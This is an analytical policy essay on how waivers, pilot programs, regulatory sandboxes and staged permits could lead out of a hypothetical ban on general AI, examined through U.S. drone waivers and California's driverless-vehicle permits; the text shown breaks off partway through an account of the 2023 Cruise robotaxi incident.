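# Waivers, pilot programs and regulatory sandboxes as stepwise exits from AI prohibitions

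## What waivers, pilots, sandboxes and staged permits are, and how they could end a ban

Waivers, pilot programs, regulatory sandboxes and staged permits are legal instruments that let selected people or firms do, under conditions, something the government forbids to everyone else. Regulators have used them for drones, driverless cars, financial products, telemedicine and genetic research. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because some proposals would ban its most capable forms, and a country that adopted such a ban would eventually have to decide whether and how to relax it. Repeal would open the field to everyone at once. An exception for a few supervised developers looks more careful, since it exposes fewer people to harm if the ban turns out to have been right, and it might produce the evidence for deciding about everyone else. We can check whether exceptions work this way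 because other industries have operated under them for years.

### The four instruments

A waiver is permission for a named applicant to depart from a rule that still binds everyone else. Some agencies call it an exemption, and tariff lawyers call it an exclusion. American drone pilots, for example, must normally keep their aircraft in sight. To fly farther, they must ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to waive that rule. Under the procedure in the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers*, the applicant describes the flight, lists what could go wrong and explains how to reduce each risk. The agency refuses applications that leave this out. The holder must still follow the other drone rules, and a pilot who breaks the terms of the waiver may also be violating the waived rule.

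A pilot program is a time-limited trial of a forbidden or unregulated activity, run to learn about it. England has had one for rental e-scooters since July 2020. Companies such as Voi and Lime may rent out scooters, but riding a privately owned one on a public road remains illegal, according to Road Safety GB's *King’s Speech ‘leaves UK e-scooter industry in limbo once again’* (2026). According to the Australian Treasury's guide *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025), evaluators of a pilot ask whether it is feasible, whether the early results look promising and whether it would work on a larger scale, rather than whether it achieved its aims, as they would for an established program.

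A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which firms test products on real users under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. A start-up might offer a new payment service to a limited number of customers for a few months while the regulator watches. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016. The *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) says that participants must keep to agreed safeguards, report incidents and hand over data, and that finishing the test gives them no right to sell the product. Sandboxes vary widely in how far they relax the rules, and lawyers can disagree about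 what a single statute allows. Ahern lists the inability to relax legal rules among the drawbacks of the European Union's AI sandboxes, whereas Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, read the EU's AI Act as allowing temporary departures from some duties.

A staged permit is a series of permissions, each wider than the last, in which the holder must pass one stage before moving to the next. Under California's rules for driverless vehicles, for example, a manufacturer tests with a safety driver on board, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety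 case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. At each stage the next one remains forbidden, and the department can still restrict a fleet's size, speed or territory. European Union law on genetically modified organisms adopts the same idea as a general principle, under which the scale of release increases step by step, and only if evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next can follow.

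In practice these overlap. A sandbox often works by granting waivers, and a staged permit can be a series of pilots. But a waiver need not be meant to teach regulators anything. The FAA decides whether a particular flight is safe, and it could do that for years without considering whether the rule itself is good.

### What a ban on general AI would forbid

General AI means a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. A ban would forbid developers to build such a system and, presumably, to run or distribute one. Its drafters would have to define the system in terms an inspector can check, such as the amount of computing used in training, scores on tests of ability, or how far the system acts on its own. Draft bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, set a higher threshold, and each defines it differently. Unlike the drone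 rule, which restricts one use of a machine that people may otherwise fly, a ban on general AI would forbid making the machine. An exception would therefore let a named developer create what the ban exists to prevent, and the supervisor would have to control the system as well as the firm.

The ban leaves tool AI legal, meaning AI that performs narrow tasks or answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. A program that reads X-rays or predicts the shape of a protein clearly qualifies. A system that answers questions on any subject is harder to classify. People use it as a tool, but its knowledge is general, and a modest amount of extra software that feeds its answers back to it as instructions can turn it into a system that takes actions. Where the drafters draw the line determines how many developers would need an exception. A narrow ban would leave most commercial AI legal and attract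 few applicants, while a broad one could cover products already in daily use and bring the authority many applications on its first day.

### Evidence about an applicant and evidence about the rule

A regulator that grants exceptions to a ban can mistake evidence about applicants for evidence about the rule. A sound waiver application shows that a particular firm, with its equipment and precautions, can do the forbidden thing without hurting anyone. Lifting the ban requires evidence that if nobody had to ask permission, the harm it exists to prevent would still not occur, or would be too small to justify the ban. Even a thousand sound applications don't show this. They are consistent with the ban being a good idea, and may even suggest that it is working, by making people prove themselves.

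Suppose ten developers are allowed to build general AI under supervision, and three years pass without a serious incident. The activity may be harmless, which would be a reason to repeal the ban. Or the conditions the authority attached may have prevented harm, which would be a reason to replace the ban with a general rule containing those conditions. But the authority may also have picked the ten most careful applicants, or ten firms and three years may be too few to show a rare harm. Either of these explanations would give little reason to change the ban.

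The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) that agencies learn from variation in how they regulate. For example, an agency can have some firms follow a rule while others, under waivers, pursue its purpose by another method. The agency can then compare the results, which may over time justify amending the rule. ACUS warns that firms that volunteer for a new practice may differ from firms on which the agency would have to impose it, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. Assigning firms at random would address the problem of volunteers, but it invites legal challenge for treating similar firms differently, and it may give some members of the public less protection than others. Firms that know they are part of an experiment may also behave strategically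 while it lasts.

Waivers are also harder to evaluate under a ban than in the ACUS scheme, where both groups of firms do the same thing by different methods. Under a ban, firms without a waiver do not carry out the activity at all, so comparing them with waiver holders can show only how much harm it causes when the holders do it. Repeal would also let in firms that never applied or that the authority turned away, and they might cause more harm. To find out, the authority would have to deliberately admit weaker applicants and watch whether the results got worse, which is a lot to ask when the technology is dangerous.

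### How exceptions end

An exception can lapse at the end of its period, after which the ban applies to the former holder as it does to everyone else. This can happen even after a successful trial. The OECD calls a test successful if it ran as planned, and the regulator may still forbid the product because of its wider effects on society.

An authority can also keep renewing a pilot. According to the Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025), the English scheme was due to finish in November 2021, but the government has extended it five times, now to May 2028. A sixteen-month trial will then have lasted almost eight years. The government granted the early extensions because the pandemic had slowed the start and the department had then issued new safety guidance. Musa (2026), in *London's e-scooter trial progresses as UK legislation remains pending*, reports that London has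 entered a third phase, and that the city's transport authority still describes the purpose as gathering evidence for future legislation. Each extension may be sensible on its own, but together they have created a long-running regime without anyone deciding to have one.

Conversion replaces individual exceptions with a general rule open to everyone who meets its conditions. American drone pilots once needed a waiver to fly at night. In January 2021 the FAA published a rule allowing routine night flights, and according to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, it cancelled all the night waivers that May. Pilots without anti-collision lights still have to apply for a waiver. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) recommends that an agency consider revising a rule once it has approved a large number of similar waivers from it. ACUS says revision can improve efficiency and transparency,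 and the procedure for changing a rule gives the public a chance to comment.

The last possibility is permanent case-by-case licensing, in which regulators never issue a general rule and each applicant needs separate approval. Drone flight beyond the pilot's sight looked like this as late as June 2026, when the FAA still listed it among the operations that need an individual waiver. From outside, such licensing is hard to distinguish from endless renewal of a trial, except that a renewed trial still has a date when someone must make a decision.

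Conversion is the only one of these endings that lifts the ban for people who never held an exception, but the others can still be acceptable. Regulators approve new medicines one by one, and few people consider that a failure. Individual licensing might be the right permanent arrangement for general AI, but it should be chosen deliberately, not left in place because nobody ended a trial.

### Learning or privilege

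Supporters of supervised exceptions expect regulators to learn from them at a scale small enough to limit the harm from mistakes. A regulator writing rules for a technology nobody may use is largely guessing. A supervised trial provides real users, data and the chance to correct problems quickly. In Nabil's account in the *Journal of Law, Economics and Policy*, the findings should then become a basis for adjusting regulations, writing new ones or repealing cumbersome laws. But Ahern finds little empirical research on what sandboxes achieve, and the OECD, whose toolkit helps governments run them, says they rarely lead to new regulation straight away. In practice, they tend to change guidance and advice instead.

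Skeptics expect sandboxes to privilege the firms they admit. *The Sandbox Paradox* (Knight and Mitchell, 2020) explains how this could happen. General reform lowers costs for every firm, but a sandbox lowers them only for the firms it admits, while their rivals pay for a full license or stay out of the market. The advantage is worth more when fewer firms share it, so firms inside have a reason to want admission restricted, and officials with discretion over admission can restrict it. The same incentives could help keep an AI ban in place. The firms best able to fight a ban are those with money, lawyers and a product ready to sell, and they are also the most likely to win an exception. Once they have one, the ban hurts only their competitors, and the campaign for general reform loses its strongest members. Supporters of the ban may not regret that, but they still have reason to worry about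 a handful of firms holding a legal monopoly on the most capable AI and having a strong incentive to defend it.

Knight and Mitchell call this a risk and say that the data were too limited to show it occurring. The e-scooter trials offer weak evidence against it. Road Safety GB reported that the industry complained of disappointment when e-scooters were left out of the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the British government's legislative plans, so an exception lasting nearly six years had not ended the industry's demand for a law. The evidence is weak because a rental company can want a secure legal footing for rentals without wanting private scooters to be legalised, since they would compete with it. A general complaint about missing legislation does not show whether the company wants both.

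Both expectations can come true in the same scheme, with a regulator that learns and holders that profit. Design seems to matter a good deal. National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), which favors AI sandboxes if governments build them well, would limit the scope and length of waivers to reduce privilege, and would write systemic reform into the statute as the purpose. Knight and Mitchell add wider admission, reasons for refusals and prompt publication of what the regulator learns. Four questions, put to every case, bring out most of what matters:

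1. Who decides admission? Wide discretion lets an official choose winners. Until 2020 an Australian scheme for financial firms did without it, and any firm that met fixed criteria could start after notifying the regulator. The answer also affects the evidence, because results from hand-picked firms say little about the rest.
2. What data does the authority collect, and what does it publish? The OECD urges regulators to publish all data and reports, yet it notes that they normally draw up testing plans with participants in strict confidence. Outsiders who cannot see what the test was for cannot judge whether the firm passed.
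3. What triggers the exit? It may be a date, a number of miles, a minister's decision or nothing at all, and a date that the authority can move without giving reasons is not much of a trigger.
4. What happened? This means which ending the exception came to, and also whether the data had anything to do with it. A ban can fall because a trial showed it to be needless, or because the industry outlasted the regulator's patience, and in the statute book the two look the same.

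## Drone flight waivers in the United States

The FAA has granted drone operators waivers under the same regulation, Part 107, both for flying at night and for flying beyond the pilot's line of sight. It replaced the night waivers with a general rule in less than five years. As of December 2026, more than ten years after issuing Part 107, it had not done the same for flights beyond line of sight. The evidence mostly doesn't explain this difference, which counts against the idea that exceptions become general rules because they produce evidence.

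### Exemptions before there was a rule

The FAA wrote its general flight rules for aircraft with people on board, and drones cannot comply with some of them. For example, the rules require aircraft to carry flight manuals, according to *Drones* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In Section 333 of a 2012 statute, Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to determine which drones could nevertheless fly safely and what kind of approval they needed. The FAA issued the first approval under that section in 2014, according to its *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026).

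These exemptions allowed flights while the FAA had no general rule for small drones. The rule was due by August 2014, but that June the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency would miss the deadline because of unresolved technological, regulatory and privacy issues (DOT OIG, 2014). Requests for exemptions grew, and the FAA struggled to keep pace, according to the trade site DRONELIFE (2017), which cited another of the inspector general's audits. The agency probably did not learn much from the flights. Auditors found that its field offices, which were supposed to oversee them, lacked basic information such as where and when most drones would be flying (DOT OIG, 2016).

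Part 107, issued in June 2016, opened routine commercial flight to drones weighing less than 55 pounds, provided that the pilot or an observer kept the aircraft in sight. This converted exemptions into a general rule, but the rule was already due in the year the FAA granted its first exemption, so experience with exemptions cannot have persuaded the government to write it.

Drones that fall outside Part 107 still need individual relief. In 2018 Congress replaced Section 333 with Section 44807, which lets the FAA approve a drone without certifying the aircraft or the pilot. The FAA has often used it for agricultural drones. In April 2026 the agency explained how it would use Section 927 of a 2024 statute to waive almost any flight rule for a drone. Applicants must make the same safety case as before, but they no longer have to show that the flight would benefit the public, and the FAA does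 not invite public comment. The agency argues that comments add little when, for example, a company is testing a component at a closed site. That may well be right, but without public comment outsiders will see less of what the exceptions are for.

### What an applicant has to show

Every applicant for a Part 107 waiver must describe the flight and its risks, and those who want to fly beyond line of sight must also explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA's Flight Standards Service reviews the application, sometimes with the office that runs air traffic control. One company complained to GAO that nobody had clear authority to make the final decision. One FAA office told another company that the agency would approve its waiver, and a different office later said it would not.

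The FAA did not tell applicants in advance which precautions it would accept. Nine of the 15 industry representatives whom GAO interviewed said that the requirements were unclear. One described trial and error, in which the applicant proposes a safeguard and waits to hear whether it is good enough. FAA officials replied that they were still working out how to assess new kinds of flight, and that the applicant had to prove the flight was safe. The FAA could hardly publish a list of acceptable precautions before it knew what was safe, but without a list, applicants often guessed wrong.

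Most applications for waivers failed. UAS Vision's *New Audit of FAA Drone Operation Waivers* reported that by early 2017 the FAA had received more than 1,000 applications and granted more than 300. DOT OIG's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) reported that the agency had refused 73 percent of requests for waivers such as those for flight over people or beyond line of sight. GAO counted 17,098 requests between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, of which the FAA approved about 20 percent and denied about 63 percent, while applicants withdrew most of the rest. Of the requests that were not withdrawn, the FAA refused roughly three in four, so applicants were doing no better than in 2018. Officials told GAO that they denied most of these applications because information was missing, so most of these denials were not findings that a flight was dangerous.

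Waiting times are harder to determine. About half of GAO's interviewees said that decisions took a long time, and the FAA advises anyone seeking an exemption to apply at least 120 days ahead. The clearest improvement is in the air carrier certificates that delivery companies need. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) cites a June 2025 inspector general's audit, which found that the average time to get a certificate fell from two and a half years to between six and eight months. (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight".) GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) recommended that the FAA collect better information on its drone spending and prepare for the possibility of charging fees.

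Approvals for flight beyond line of sight have recently sped up. The FAA had issued 190 such waivers to 134 operators by October 2024. By December 2025 it had approved more than 1,000, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) explains that the agency has started using AI to process Part 107 applications. This may account for part of the increase.

### How night flight became routine

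Night flight is the clearest American example of a waiver becoming a general rule. Under the 2021 rule, pilots need no waiver to fly at night if they have passed an updated knowledge test or taken updated training, and the drone carries flashing lights visible from at least three miles away. Almost any pilot can meet these conditions, and an inspector can easily check them. The same rule allowed four categories of drone to fly over people without a waiver.

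FAA officials told GAO that they had based the rule on lessons from earlier waivers. When GAO asked for proof, they could not document which lessons the drafters had used, or how. The agency kept no separate record of what reviewers learned from applications, and officials said that extracting data on individual applications from its database would take a significant amount of programming. Officials who spent four years reading applications presumably learned how competent pilots handle darkness. They may have told the colleagues who drafted the rule and left no written record, but nobody outside the agency can check whether they did.

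The waiver system was poorly designed to establish a clean accident record, which would be the obvious evidence for opening night flight to everyone. DOT OIG found that few waiver holders had been inspected by 2018, so the FAA could not be sure that they were following the terms of their waivers. A count of accidents also means little without a count of flights, since one holder may fly every night and another never. The FAA collects flight data only from holders whose waivers it rates as medium or high risk. This excludes routine waivers, which are the closest to becoming a general rule.

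The night rule therefore looks more like a sensible judgment about a simple safeguard than a conclusion from a trial. It may still have been a good decision. A regulator can reasonably act on thin evidence when mistakes are easy to correct, and the FAA could have tightened the rule after a few accidents involving small aircraft if the lights had turned out to be inadequate.

### Ten years of waiting to fly beyond line of sight

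The FAA convened an advisory committee on flight beyond line of sight in June 2021, five months after it published the night rule. The committee delivered its recommendations in March 2022, and the agency expected at the time to publish a proposal in early 2024. In 2024, Congress set a deadline of September 16 for the proposal and gave the FAA another 16 months after publication to finish the rule. The agency missed the September deadline. Part of the delay was outside its control. Robbins, of the drone industry association AUVSI, testified to Congress that the draft stayed at the Transportation Department until mid-November 2024, when it went to the White House for review. A presidential order in June 2025 required a proposal by July 6, and the FAA published it on August 7.

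Under this proposal, called Part 108, a company that shows its systems meet safety standards could fly drones beyond line of sight in a wide range of places without requesting a waiver each time. Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company, which would train its own staff and appoint a safety supervisor. Pilots would no longer need a traditional certificate, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

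The comment period closed in October 2025, but the FAA reopened it in January 2026 on two points, which aircraft must broadcast their position and who must give way to whom. The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10, 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline. Until the FAA publishes the rule, operators continue to apply for waivers and exemptions.

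### The pilot programs

Besides granting waivers, the FAA gathered evidence through the Integration Pilot Program, which began in 2018. Ten state, local and tribal governments, later nine, worked with drone companies to test advanced flights, and they made more than 21,000 before the program ended in October 2020. One purpose was to help develop new rules, and the obvious group to use the results was the advisory committee on flight beyond line of sight. But the FAA did not publish its final report until December 2021, and the committee wrote that it never had the report to work from. FAA officials blamed the long review on the need to consult people outside the agency. In DOT OIG (2022), the inspector general concluded that problems with planning and data requirements had held the program back, and that some of these problems remained in its successor.

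The successor program, BEYOND, started in October 2020 with eight of the same governments. The FAA meant it to help the industry move from waivers to established rules. By the end of its first phase in 2024, participants had made 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond line of sight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The June 2025 audit gives several reasons to discount this evidence, including that two participants accounted for 95 percent of the flights beyond line of sight. Only about 2 percent of those flights took place without a visual observer, a person posted to watch the sky around the drone.

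The observers matter because a general rule depends on whether drones can avoid other aircraft when nobody is watching. On a flight with an observer, the drone is beyond the pilot's sight, but someone is still looking out for traffic. Such a flight can show that the radio link and batteries work over long distances, but it shows very little about whether the observer was necessary. Operators also consider flying without observers essential to profitability, so the program mostly tested a kind of flight that the companies did not want to sell.

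Even the 2 percent figure is questionable. The FAA's data showed one operator flying with observers, but the operator told auditors it had flown without them. The auditors also found that the FAA had put some operators under the wrong program. They concluded that the agency "is not using comprehensive data to inform rulemaking" and found that it had stopped collecting data on social and economic benefits, although measuring these was one of the program's goals. The FAA agreed to all seven of their recommendations, including a single searchable store for flight data.

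A better example of learning comes from North Texas, where since July 2024 the FAA has let several companies fly drones beyond line of sight in the same airspace, using shared traffic software to coordinate. According to GAO, the agency wrote in its Part 108 proposal that these flights had shown that companies can largely run such a traffic system themselves. This finding can be traced from a supervised exception to a proposed rule. It helped that the trial had a specific question to answer and that several companies shared the airspace, as they would under the rule.

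Congress has extended BEYOND to 2029, and in August 2026 the FAA announced that it had room for up to eight new participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026). They should make the data less lopsided, but they will join too late to inform the rule that was then under White House review. The FAA could still use their findings to amend the rule.

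### Why one took so much longer

Night flights are easier to make safe than flights beyond the pilot's sight, because lights and training deal with most of the problems of darkness, while a drone the pilot cannot see needs another way to detect hazards. In 2023 FAA officials told GAO that they could not write a workable rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight until the industry had developed a standard for technology that detects and avoids other aircraft, and that companies had not managed to make such equipment small and light enough.

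Most waiver holders rely on ADS-B, a system through which many crewed aircraft broadcast their position. A drone operator with a receiver can detect these aircraft from miles away, but gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters do not broadcast, and military and police aircraft may sometimes switch their transmitters off. The FAA can manage that risk under a waiver by looking at the particular place and operation. Many of the waivers are similar, which seems to favor the kind of rule revision that ACUS recommends, but a general rule has to deal with the risk wherever drones might fly.

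Drones must now yield to all other aircraft. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in many places have to yield to drones, though not when using an airport, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas. This would burden private pilots, who never applied for a drone waiver and have nothing to gain from one. Some drone manufacturers want more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters. Private pilots' organizations respond that many older aircraft cannot reasonably take the equipment, and that drones, as the newcomers, should avoid other aircraft. No number of safe flights by waiver holders can settle this dispute, because it is about who should bear the burden of safety. Night flight raised no such dispute, since the drone pilot buys the lights and nobody else has to change anything.

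Outside the busiest airspace, the FAA's proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only over the most densely populated areas. CSIS objects that the number of people on the ground indicates how bad a crash would be for them, not how likely a drone is to hit a helicopter. Crop dusters, for instance, may fly low over sparsely populated farmland.

Waivers also provide little evidence about the effects of crowding. The FAA limits ADS-B transmitters on drones partly because large numbers of them could saturate the frequencies, a problem that a few hundred permit holders would never encounter. Similarly, if the dangers of general AI depended on how many systems were running or how they interacted, ten supervised developers might operate safely for years without encountering those dangers.

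The difficulty of the problem explains only part of the delay. GAO found in 2023 that the FAA had no comprehensive strategy for drones, and in March 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation to write one as open. California has test-mile thresholds for driverless cars, but no number of safe drone flights obliged the FAA to write a rule. The agency faced only deadlines from Congress and the president, which it missed in 2014, 2024 and 2025.

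### Whether large operators gained from the delay

The delay is most likely to have favored large companies in drone delivery. A drone company needs an air carrier certificate to carry other people's goods for pay beyond line of sight, and the FAA built the five-phase certification process for conventional airlines. By September 2022 the agency had received 48 requests and certified four companies: Wing, UPS, Amazon and Zipline. Some of the other applicants may have been unprepared or applied only recently, so the numbers do not prove that the process kept out good competitors. But a certificate took two and a half years on average, and a company with a rich parent could wait that long more easily than a start-up could. By 2025 only seven operators were certified.

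Two large companies, Amazon and Wing, had representatives on the advisory committee whose 70 recommendations became the basis for Part 108, the next set of rules. Part 108's emphasis on company-run training and supervision probably suits a firm with an operations center better than a pilot working alone. Complaints of favoritism go back to the first pilot program. In *AAAC, and BEYOND, The No-Confidence Game* (2022), a contributor to the trade site sUAS News objected to the program's ten "winners" and wanted a program open to the whole country.

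Waivers for flight beyond line of sight, however, were never limited to a small group. Public universities and energy companies were among the 134 holders in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the FAA had also approved waivers for police and fire services and for individuals. Knight and Mitchell's theory predicts that those inside the scheme would defend the restriction against those outside, but the industry did not behave that way. AUVSI and another trade group met White House officials in late 2024 to press for the release of the proposed rule. An association speaks for many members, so its lobbying does not show what Amazon or Wing wanted privately. Still, both companies had an obvious reason to want the rule, because Part 108 would let them expand without asking the FAA for permission each time. The delay probably gave a few delivery companies a head start, but there is little sign that they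 tried to prolong it.

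## Driverless-vehicle permits in California

Unlike the FAA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets a distance that companies must drive before they can apply for each wider permission. Some companies have reached the last stage and now sell rides to the public. But the required distances are far too short to show that a driverless car is safe, and a company that has passed every stage still needs a permit.

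### From a safety driver to a paid service

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits running a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as state law and the DMV's regulations permit. The legislature passed the underlying statute in 2012, and testing rules followed in 2014. Autoblog (2014) reported that a manufacturer then needed $5 million in insurance and paid $150 to register ten vehicles and 20 drivers for a year. The insurance requirement has not changed, but the fee is now $3,600 and the permit lasts two years.

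A company first tests with a trained driver behind the wheel, ready to take over at any moment. The driver must have a good record, with no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. Before testing on public roads, the company must test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble those roads as closely as practicable. Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the company may not charge them.

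The second permit lets the company test with nobody in the driver's seat. To apply, it must have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a test driver. Those miles must cover the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours the company designed the system for. The company must also maintain a communication link with the vehicle and publish a plan for how police and firefighters can approach, stop and move it. It must notify local authorities where and when it will test, but it doesn't need their consent.

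The last permit is for deployment, which means operating outside a testing program. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles of testing, without a driver. A car that still needs a person ready to take over can go directly from testing with a driver to deployment. The DMV must also give public notice and find that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. The regulations do not define that phrase, according to the law firm Covington, so a company that meets the mileage requirement could still be denied a permit.

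A robotaxi company needs approval from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV decides whether the vehicle may drive itself, and the commission, which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies, decides whether the company may carry passengers for money. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements.

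### The rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted a comprehensive revision of its rules that ended the ban on autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The ban had covered testing as well as commercial use, so no California trial of heavy trucks could have shown that it was unnecessary. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep driverless heavy trucks out of the state, and the DMV then worked on rules to admit them, according to Mishra (2026) for Reuters. Experience with cars presumably gave officials some confidence, but heavy trucks need more room to stop and do more damage in a crash.

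Trucks must complete a million test miles, 500,000 in each of two stages, before driverless deployment. Up to 400,000 of the miles in each stage may come from other states if the company gives the DMV the same reports it would file for California. This lets California use evidence from places that allowed what it had forbidden, which would be impossible under a worldwide ban. Driverless trucks still may not carry bulk liquids, oversize loads or hazardous materials that require a warning placard. They may use streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses.

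Every type of permit now covers a particular set of conditions, and a company needs a modification to go beyond them. Seven kinds of change require one, including a new area, a new type of road or different operating hours. For each modification, a company must drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. The staged approach therefore also applies within each stage, so a company with permission to drive in one city at night needs separate approval to drive on the freeway. But when the DMV approves a modification to a driverless testing permit, the two-year term starts again, so a company that keeps expanding postpones its renewal each time.

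Every applicant must now describe its safety case, covering 14 subjects including testing, cybersecurity, remote assistance and what the company does after a crash. Until now, American manufacturers could choose whether to write safety assessments for the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which did not approve or reject them. The DMV will evaluate the safety case and may consult outside experts. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies need only describe their evidence, because the full material may be too technical and voluminous. Reviewers will therefore start from the company's own summary and will have to know what to ask for if something is missing.

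The rules also narrow what companies must report. Previously they had to report every "disengagement", meaning any time autonomous mode was turned off, even if a test driver was only being careful. Now they report a takeover only when the system failed in a way that prevented it from doing its part of the driving. Industry representatives had requested this change, and the DMV agreed that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. That is plausible, since a company with cautious test drivers would have looked worse than one with reckless drivers. But the company now has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a failure or a precaution, and it has an incentive to choose precaution because it wants further permits.

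Other reports leave less room for judgment. Companies must send the DMV their federal crash reports, and each month they must report miles driven, hard braking and any driverless vehicle that got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it. Under the DMV's definition, braking is hard if the vehicle loses at least three meters per second of speed while decelerating at more than five meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. A company could conceal such an event only by falsifying data.

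The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, normally after 15 days' notice but immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also impose milder restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, fewer hours, a ban on certain roads or the return of a test driver to the car. The permit holder can demand a hearing. To have a restriction lifted, the holder must explain, with data, how it fixed the problem. The milder options matter because a regulator that can only shut a company down may hesitate to act.

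### What 50,000 miles can show

Suppose a company completes the 50,000 miles without a death. If the true death rate is *p* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Statisticians find the highest rate reasonably consistent with this record by setting the probability to 5 percent and solving for *p*. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the answer is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after *n* miles with no events, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

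For 50,000 miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is 3/50,000 per mile, or 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimated the American death rate in 2024 at about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Driving 50,000 miles without a death can't rule out that a car is 5,000 times as deadly as the average human driver. For the 500,000 miles that apply to trucks, the upper bound is still 500 times the average rate. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a better than 99 percent chance of completing the 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

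In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the 2024 rate, the required distance would be about 250 million miles.

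This is the best case, in which no one dies during the test. With one death, the same method would require about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only showing that it is below a certain level, would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for 96 deaths at the human rate. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

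Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can estimate their rates sooner. The table applies the rule of three to Kalra and Paddock's rates for human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 50,000 miles at that rate | Expected in 500,000 miles | Miles without an event needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 275 million |
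| Reported injury | 77 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 million |

California's 50,000-mile threshold is too low to establish safety even for ordinary crashes, since an average human driver would cover that distance without a reported crash about nine times out of ten. It is also easy to reach. Ten cars averaging 25 miles per hour for eight hours a day would do it in 25 days. A clean 50,000 miles can show that the car does not have a fault that appears more than about once every 17,000 miles. That would catch a system that regularly misreads traffic lights, so the test is a sensible screen before removing the driver, but the DMV would be wrong to treat passing it as proof that a system is good.

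During the first stage the evidence is even weaker, because the test driver is there to prevent crashes, like the visual observers on the BEYOND drone flights, so reports of system failures matter more than the crash count. The testing rules require the distance and an assessment of the data, but they do not set a maximum number of failures or crashes per mile. The DMV decides whether the results are good enough.

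Judging the risk of rare crashes from common ones also requires assuming that a car with fewer minor crashes will have fewer deadly ones. That seems reasonable for human drivers, since speeding and drinking cause both. But a computer may fail in ways that people do not, and a driverless car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions yet cause a deadly one in a situation its designers never considered. Regulators can accept that uncertainty on the roads because they can correct a fault after the first deaths, but they could not count on having that chance with a catastrophic risk.

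### The Cruise suspension

By the autumn of 2023, Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, many times the distance California required. On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers had intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

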